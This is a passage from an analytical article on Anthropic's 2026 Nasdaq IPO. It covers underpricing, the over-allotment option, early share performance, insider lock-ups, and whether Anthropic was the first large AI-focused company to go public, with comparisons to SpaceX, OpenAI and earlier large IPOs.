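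Despite the low fee rate, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each earned about $113 million for underwriting 200.9 million Anthropic shares. According to a Reuters count relayed by EconoTimes, each bank had already made more than $330 million from US IPOs in 2026, so the Anthropic deal added about a third.

### Underpricing

Ritter calls the second cost "money left on the table":

Money left on the table = (first closing price − offer price) × shares sold

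For Anthropic's base offering, that is ($97.17 − $83) × 980 million, or $13.9 billion. The table uses base shares for every company.

| Offering | Offer price | First close | First-day return | Money left on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $135 | about $162 | about 20% | about $15 billion |
| Anthropic | $83 | $97.17 | 17% | $13.9 billion |
| Alibaba | $68 | $93.89 | 38% | $8.3 billion |
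| Visa | $44 | $56.50 | 28% | $5.1 billion |
| General Motors, common stock | $33 | $34.19 | 4% | $0.6 billion |
| Facebook | $38 | $38.23 | 1% | $0.1 billion |

SpaceX's row is estimated from the rise in its reported value, from about $1.75 trillion at the offer price to $2.1 trillion at the first close. Rounding in those values could move the result by a couple of billion dollars either way, so Anthropic may have left more money on the table than SpaceX did. SpaceX's estimated first close happens to match the $162 maximum price in its European prospectus.

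Existing shareholders of both companies bear these costs by ending up with smaller stakes. At $97.17 a share instead of $83, Anthropic could have raised the same $81.3 billion by selling 837 million shares rather than 980 million. The other 143 million shares are about 1.1% of the company. The seven technology companies in the private placement also paid $83 a share, which gave them a first-day gain of $4.4 billion.

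Anthropic and its banks probably expected the gain. In the hours before trading began, futures contracts implied a 25% rise from the offer price, and earlier unofficial "grey market" trades implied about 27% (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*).

A company can have good reasons to leave some of that gain to investors. Too high a price can make the offering fail, and a company that plans to sell more stock later wants its first buyers to be happy. Investors also have little reason to reveal how much they would pay if the company then charges them all of it. The banks have a less respectable motive, since they choose which clients get the cheap shares, and those clients can repay them with trading business.

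#### What usually happens

Ritter's tables put the average first-day return on US IPOs since 1980 at about 19%. Anthropic's 17% was close to that average but low for a company that had raised its price. IPOs priced above their original range have had an average first-day return of about 50%, against about 11% for those priced within it. But the dot-com boom of 1999 and 2000 greatly raised the 50% average, which also gives every IPO equal weight regardless of size.

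The average IPO has trailed the stock market by close to 20 percentage points over the three years after its first day of trading. Investors who bought at the offer price did better because they also got the first-day gain. Most of the shortfall comes from companies with small sales, so the average may not be much use for predicting how shares in a company with Anthropic's revenue will perform.

First-day returns have been a poor guide to later returns among the largest IPOs. Facebook had the weakest first day in the table, and its shares lost more than half their value within four months. Yet three years after listing they had more than doubled, while Alibaba's shares, which had a much stronger first day, had risen about 90% from their first close. GM's shares had gained little more than a tenth after three years, while the S&P 500 index rose by about half.

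#### The trouble with using the first close

The first closing price reflects only that day's trades. Buyers were competing for about 8% of Anthropic's shares, and some had placed IPO orders that went unfilled. The formula makes the untested assumption that investors would have paid $97.17 a share for all 980 million base shares.

The answer also changes quickly with the date:

| Closing price used | Price | Gap to the offer price × 980 million shares |
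|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | $13.9 billion |
| 20 November | $88.91 | $5.8 billion |
| 25 November | about $82.79 | −$0.2 billion |
| 4 December | about $124.59 | $40.8 billion |

By this measure, Anthropic had slightly overcharged investors as of 25 November, but nine days later it had given away half the value of the offering. It is hard to treat either result as a sound judgement of the offer price. The best argument for using the first close is that little news has arrived by then. The first close is a reasonable measure of the first investors' paper gains, but a weak measure of what the shares were worth.

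### How the over-allotment option supports a price

The over-allotment option lets the banks support a new stock without betting their own money on it. In Anthropic's case it worked like this:

1. The banks sold investors 1,127 million shares at $83, which left them "short" 147 million shares that they didn't yet have.
2. Below $83, they could buy the missing shares on the exchange, supporting the price and making a profit.
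3. Above $83, buying on the exchange would lose money, about $2.1 billion at the first day's close, so they could take the shares from Anthropic instead.

The banks can also combine the two, buying some shares on the exchange and taking the rest from the company.

Facebook's IPO shows how limited underwriters' price support can be. On the first day, its banks bought shares around $38 to cover a short position of 63.2 million shares, while investors traded more than 500 million. The purchases helped the stock close just above the offer price, but it fell 11% in the next session.

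#### The timing of Anthropic's exercise

Morgan Stanley, which handled price support for Anthropic's banks, exercised the full greenshoe option after one day of trading, although it had 30 days to decide. The decision became public on 20 November, as the stock was falling. The shares traded as low as $85 that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026). Carsten Hesse of the German bank Berenberg said investors were "losing an important potential source of buying support".

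Hesse was right about the buying that investors had lost. To cover their short position on the exchange, the banks would have had to buy 147 million shares, more than the roughly 118 million that all investors traded on 3 December. But buying there makes sense for the banks only below $83, the price at which they could buy from Anthropic. At $85, they would have paid $2 more per share.

The stock fell below the offer price five days later, closing at about $82.79 on 25 November. An open short position might have helped then, but the shares rose 11% in the next session without one, so the early exercise probably did investors little harm.

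If the banks had waited and bought all the shares on the exchange, Anthropic would have raised $12.2 billion less, and SpaceX would have kept the record for the largest final total.

By exercising the option early, the banks gave up a position that would have made money if the stock fell below $83 and lost nothing if it rose. Banks still tend to exercise early when a stock has jumped, mostly for practical reasons. Buyers expect their shares at the closing, and without the option shares the banks would have to borrow stock or ask some buyers to wait. Early exercise also gets the company its money sooner and lets it know how much it has raised. Profiting from a fall in a client's shares also looks bad, even when the bank is doing its job.

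Anthropic's timing was normal for the largest deals. Visa's banks exercised their option two days after pricing, and Alibaba's and SpaceX's banks had exercised theirs by the Monday after their Friday debuts. Hesse's complaint drew attention because Anthropic's stock fell on the day of the announcement.

### Anthropic's shares since listing

Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The stock had lost most of its gain by the close.

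| Date | Price | Change from the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November | $88.91 | +7% |
| 25 November | about $82.79 | 0% |
| 27 November | about $91.88 | +11% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +28% |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +35% |
| 3 December | $119.68 | +44% |
| 4 December | about $124.59 | +50% |
| 7 December | $115.68 | +39% |

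The approximate prices are calculated from reported daily changes, including the 10.98% and 15.86% gains in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

Investors who bought at the open did much worse than those who got shares in the IPO at the offer price. They were down 13% by the first close and 26% by 25 November, and did not break even until 2 December. The IPO buyers were never far below what they had paid at any close in the table.

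Some of the early weakness came from the wider market. US share indexes hit seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). The next day Nvidia fell 14%. By then the Nasdaq Composite had lost 17.9% since 6 October (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

But Anthropic often moved against the market. On 23 November, AI infrastructure shares surged while Anthropic's fell. Citing this contrast, Moadel (2026) asked in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* whether the stock was headed for $75 or even $50. It was above $100 a week later. On 4 December, Anthropic gained 4.1% while the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.4% and closed at 24,187, according to Chinese market reports. Over that week, the index rose 0.2% and Anthropic's shares rose about 36%.

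Anthropic also outperformed over the longer period. Its stock rose 30% from 20 November to 7 December, while the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, rose about 5%. Starting on 20 November makes Anthropic's gain look larger because its shares had just dropped 8.5%. Measured from the first close, its gain was 19%, but the index's return was also lower because it too had fallen on 20 November. Over that period Nvidia's shares fell 10% and Oracle's fell 14%, according to *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (Moadel, 2026). The $905 billion market value in the same article is low because it counts only Class A shares.

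Nobody has convincingly explained the rally. One jump coincided with a proposal for federal AI policy from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 3 December gain followed a joint call by large technology companies for stronger encryption. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) warned that the timing didn't prove Amodei's proposal had caused the jump. Some investors may also have been buying ahead of Anthropic's possible entry into the Nasdaq-100, which would require funds that track the index to buy the stock. Nasdaq was due to announce changes to the index on 11 December.

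Analysts did not foresee the speed of the rise either. When trading began, the five who recommended buying had an average price target of about $116, Dina reported. Price targets are usually set for about a year ahead, and the stock passed this one in two weeks.

### SpaceX's shares since June

SpaceX's stock rose faster after its IPO, climbing above $225, at least 67% over the offer price, but by early August it had fallen below the offer price (Brown, 2026, *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*). An investor who bought near the top had lost about 40% in less than two months.

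The Nasdaq didn't start falling until October, so a falling market can't explain that slide. A more likely cause was the approach of 6 August, when insiders would be free to sell a very large block of stock. The early price may also have been too high. Later in the year, SpaceX became harder to judge as a stock in its own right. Its shares rose more than 3% on 30 November on reports that it was close to a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company.

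Anthropic's first three weeks of trading are weak evidence of how its shares will perform later. SpaceX's offering also looked very successful for investors at first, but its shares then fell.

### When insiders could sell

The traditional lock-up keeps employees and early investors from selling for 180 days after the IPO. Large companies increasingly release the shares in stages, so that insiders don't all sell on the same day.

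| Company | When existing holders could sell after the IPO |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some staff and directors on the first day, then stages over about a year |
| SpaceX | A large release after eight weeks |
| Facebook | Stages, beginning after three months |
| General Motors | After six months |
| Alibaba | Mostly after six months, or a year for the largest holders |
| Visa | Mostly after three years |

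Anthropic was the most generous of the six to its staff. In August it was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*, but staff could ultimately sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Together with former employees, consultants and directors other than the founders, they could sell up to 315 million shares, according to the prospectus, cited in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

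Those 315 million shares were worth $30.6 billion at the first close. Existing stockholders had sold only 23.6 million shares in the IPO itself, a figure that understates insiders' opportunity to cash out. How many of the 315 million they sold is unknown. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, which is enough to include heavy insider selling but doesn't prove that any took place.

More shares follow on a fixed schedule:

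| Date | Additional shares insiders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| After the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

By 2 February, the number of shares free to trade will have grown from the 1.13 billion in the IPO to about 2.75 billion. SpaceX's increase was more abrupt. Brown reported that the 6 August release alone could have more than quadrupled the number of tradable shares.

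MarketWatch argued that this supply of shares could push Anthropic's price down for a year. The argument is reasonable, but the dates are public, and investors who expect a fall on 15 December can sell before then. Facebook's shares fell 6% in August 2012, when its first lock-up ended and freed about 270 million shares, but they rose 13% on the day in November when roughly 800 million more were freed.

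Insiders' willingness to sell matters more than the number of shares they are allowed to sell. Amazon and Google may want to keep their large stakes in Anthropic because they also do business with it. Employees have a stronger reason to sell because many depend on the company for both their salary and most of their savings.

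## Whether Anthropic was the first AI company of this size to go public

News reports called Anthropic's IPO a first for the AI industry but differed on what kind of first. The Associated Press story in Marketplace described Anthropic as the "first major artificial intelligence lab to become a publicly traded company". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, called it "the first major frontier artificial-intelligence model developer to do an IPO". Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time. A third version, of unclear origin, is that Anthropic was the first fully AI-focused company of this size to go public.

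In October, Primack (2026) had correctly made the much smaller claim, in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, that Anthropic would probably "beat OpenAI to the public markets".

Whether Anthropic was the first depends on what counts as an AI company, how large it has to be and what kind of listing qualifies. An AI company might develop models, supply the chips and computing that models need, or sell software that uses AI, and it might have other businesses too. If size is ignored, Anthropic was not the first. The American software company C3.ai, which trades under the ticker "AI", raised about $650 million in New York in 2020. SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, raised about $740 million in Hong Kong in 2021.

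The listing condition matters less, though it excludes Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet develops frontier models and is publicly traded, but Google went public in 2004 as a search engine company.

### The smaller AI companies that listed first

Four companies that depend almost entirely on AI went public in the 20 months before Anthropic did. The table shows the approximate size of each offering, excluding over-allotment options.

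| Company | What it sells | Listing | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | AI computing | Nasdaq, March 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| Zhipu | AI models | Hong Kong, January 2026 | $0.56 billion |
| MiniMax | AI models | Hong Kong, January 2026 | $0.62 billion |
| Cerebras | AI chips and computing | Nasdaq, May 2026 | $5.5 billion |
| Anthropic | AI models | Nasdaq, November 2026 | $81.3 billion |

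The companies most similar to Anthropic are Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that train their own large models and sell access to them. Zhipu listed on 8 January and MiniMax the next day, so Zhipu has a better claim than Anthropic to be the first developer of large language models to hold an IPO.

The Associated Press can still be right, but only because of the word "major". The US government had restricted American exports to Zhipu in January 2025, which suggests it considered the company important. In financial terms, though, the two Chinese companies were far smaller than Anthropic, whose base offering was almost 70 times as large as theirs combined.

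CoreWeave and Cerebras don't contradict the claims about labs and model developers, because CoreWeave rents out data centres full of Nvidia's chips, while Cerebras designs its own chips and also sells computing time on them. But both depend on AI as much as Anthropic does, so only their size rules them out as earlier examples of a "fully AI-focused company". Anthropic raised about 15 times as much as Cerebras and 54 times as much as CoreWeave.

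### How much of SpaceX was an AI company

SpaceX is a harder case because its IPO was nearly as large as Anthropic's and came five months earlier. In February 2026 it had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX called Grok "one of the world's most advanced frontier models" in its prospectus, so by its own description it was a frontier developer when it went public.

In its prospectus, SpaceX reports AI as one of three businesses, alongside rockets and satellite internet. It restates earlier results as if it had already owned xAI, which makes 2025 comparable with 2026.

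| Measure | AI business | All of SpaceX | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $3.2 billion | $18.7 billion | 17% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | $4.7 billion | 17% |
| Capital spending, 2025 | $12.7 billion | $20.7 billion | 61% |
| Capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | $7.7 billion | $10.1 billion | 76% |
| SpaceX's estimate of its possible market | $26.5 trillion | $28.5 trillion | 93% |

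SpaceX earned most of its revenue from satellite internet but spent most of its money on AI. Its connectivity business had revenue of $11.4 billion in 2025, mostly from its Starlink internet service. The AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year, while the rest of the company had an operating profit of $3.8 billion, leaving SpaceX with an overall operating loss of $2.6 billion.

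Even 17% overstates how much SpaceX earned from AI, because the AI business includes advertising on X. Only about 117 million of the 550 million people who used X or Grok each month used Grok's AI features. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted that the whole AI unit's first-quarter revenue was about a third less than Twitter (now X) had once made by itself in a quarter.

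SpaceX didn't say how much of its IPO proceeds would go to AI. If it divided the $75 billion the way it divided its recent capital spending, AI would get $46 billion to $57 billion. Even the lower figure is about eight times what Cerebras raised. SpaceX's offering was therefore very probably the largest fundraising for AI in any IPO until Anthropic's, even though most of SpaceX's revenue came from outside AI.

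#### Anthropic as SpaceX's customer

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, including about 325,000 Nvidia chips, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate in May and June 2026. At the full rate, the deal would add $15 billion a year to SpaceX's revenue, nearly five times what its AI business brought in during 2025.

Adding the rent to annualized first-quarter revenue would raise AI's share of SpaceX's revenue from 17% to about 54%. Most of that AI revenue would come from renting computers to a competitor, which is CoreWeave's kind of business, and relatively little from Grok. The income is also less secure than the three-year term suggests, because after the first three months either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

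SpaceX's investors were thus betting partly on Anthropic months before they could buy its shares.

### Which wording holds up

| Description | Verdict |
|---|---|
| First AI company to go public | False, by many years |
| First major AI lab to become a public company | Defensible if "major" excludes Zhipu and MiniMax, and if SpaceX doesn't count as a lab |
| First major developer of frontier models to hold an IPO | Too broad, because SpaceX already owned Grok |
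| First fully AI-focused company of this scale to go public | True |

Reuters left SpaceX out of the ranking, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as an AI investment in the same sentence. The story described Anthropic as following SpaceX's offering "as investors jump at the chance for exposure to the fast-growing industry", meaning AI. Reuters could defend its wording by arguing that SpaceX is a rocket and internet company that also owns a model developer, or that Grok was not a major model.

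Anthropic was the first fully AI-focused company of this size to go public, whether size means money raised or company value. SpaceX's is the only earlier IPO that raised a similar amount, and most of SpaceX's revenue came from businesses other than AI. Saudi Aramco was also of similar size by company value, but it is an oil company.

The claim is therefore accurate but not very impressive, because with so few IPOs this large, Anthropic was bound to be first at almost anything that distinguishes it from SpaceX. A lower size requirement makes the claim more informative. Anthropic would still be first if the threshold were $10 billion raised instead of just under $81 billion, since none of the four smaller companies came close to $10 billion. It would be more precise to call Anthropic the first company mainly selling its own AI models to raise more than $10 billion in an IPO.

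### OpenAI's plan to list in 2027

Anthropic might not have been first if OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had moved faster. On 8 June, a week after Anthropic announced its confidential filing, ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also filed confidentially.

OpenAI's schedule slipped over the summer. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an IPO in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that Altman considered it an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO, given the work still needed on safety and on cooperation between the industry and governments.

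OpenAI may well have waited for safety reasons, but it had commercial reasons too. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year by the end of November, nearly 20% below target. A month earlier, Anthropic's had reached about $81 billion a year. OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a funding round that would value it at $1.25 trillion. The round would raise $20 billion, enough to last a little over five months at that rate of spending.

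As of early December, OpenAI still planned to list in 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready by then (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 3 December he told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important measure, ahead of weekly users. He wanted them to plan around six months instead of two years. "We're going to become a public company," he wrote, and he warned of closer scrutiny of its business results.

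The memo reads like preparation for a prospectus. Investors in an IPO can compare OpenAI's revenue directly with Anthropic's, but OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing, are harder to value. OpenAI also said that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

OpenAI could also take Anthropic's record, but at a value of $1.25 trillion it would have to sell about 7.5% of its shares to pass Anthropic's $93.5 billion. Anthropic sold 6.2% of its shares on a fully diluted basis, which is how private funding rounds usually value a company. The same portion of OpenAI would raise about $78 billion, unless investors valued the company more highly.

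### What Anthropic's shareholders were betting on

Visa and Alibaba had long-established businesses that were profitable when they listed, excluding the costs of Visa's lawsuits. Each also depended on one main activity, card payments for Visa and Chinese online shopping for Alibaba, so dependence on one activity doesn't by itself distinguish Anthropic from them.

Anthropic's shareholders were relying on more conditions than Visa's were in 2008. Visa's mostly needed shoppers to keep paying by card, as they had for decades. Anthropic's needed three things that had little history behind them: businesses had to keep paying for AI, Anthropic had to keep its models among the best, and the price of computing had to stay low enough to leave a profit.

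Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, an investment firm that had put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the IPO, told Reuters that his firm's thesis was that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". He thought Anthropic arguably had the best chance of staying there.

The evidence on that thesis was mixed. Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year at the end of September, up from just over 1,500 nine months before. But Meta, one of its largest customers, was trying to use Claude less as it built more of its own AI. And in a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their AI costs had gone over budget. If slightly weaker models are good enough for most work, being at the frontier is worth less than Singlehurst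 supposed.

Reuters also cited data from Ramp, which handles business expenses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of the AI spending Ramp tracked, and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8%. These figures cover only one model from each company, so they are weaker evidence against Anthropic than they appear.

Anthropic's prospectus described another risk outside its control. Some of its computing suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips and build data centres. If they lost that financing, the computing Anthropic had ordered might arrive late, cost more or never arrive. A fall in investors' enthusiasm for AI could therefore hurt Anthropic's operations as well as its share price. Visa had no comparable problem because its network was already running when it went public.

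If SpaceX's AI business failed completely, its shareholders would still own Starlink, the main part of a connectivity business that made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. That business would not come close to supporting a valuation of $1.75 trillion, but Anthropic's shareholders have no equivalent to fall back on.

Some investors wanted this kind of concentration. They could already own a piece of Anthropic through Amazon, which held nearly 15% of it, or Google, which held about 14%, according to Dina. But buying those stocks also meant investing in Amazon's retail business or Google's search engine. The IPO gave the public its first chance to buy shares in a leading American model developer without another large business attached.

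### What the IPO tested

Many people treated Anthropic's IPO as a test of the whole AI industry because the company was so purely an AI business. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week in key test for AI boom* (2026), Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance Capital predicted that it was "going to be a turning point for the AI sector". He expected it to affect even companies with no connection to AI, especially those planning their own IPOs. Callie Cox of the financial planning firm Plancorp called it "an important barometer for investors' AI appetite", but added that popular IPOs seldom do well right away.

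The doubts were more about profits than technology. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Could Offer $64.4 Billion in Shares; $62.5 Billion for Anthropic* (2026) cited an Al Jazeera report that investors were asking whether AI companies could ever earn enough to justify their valuations. The question became more pressing as Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global, began covering the stock without a rating or price target.

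CoreWeave's IPO in March 2025 went poorly by comparison. The company had hoped to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each but sold 37.5 million at $40. Anthropic received orders for several times the shares it offered, then raised both the price and the number of shares during a sell-off in AI stocks.

That was a clear success for Anthropic but a poor indicator of how the AI industry was doing. Anthropic's shares rose over their first weeks of trading, while Nvidia's and Oracle's fell. If Cox had been right, Anthropic's shares and other AI shares should have moved roughly together.

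Investors seem to have been choosing between AI companies more than judging AI as a whole. OpenAI was having trouble raising $20 billion within weeks of Anthropic raising $117.6 billion from its IPO and private placement. When OpenAI's disappointing revenue was reported on 3 December, AI stocks fell, but Anthropic's rose about 11% over that day and the next. Other news may explain some of that gain, but it is consistent with investors thinking that OpenAI was losing sales to Anthropic.
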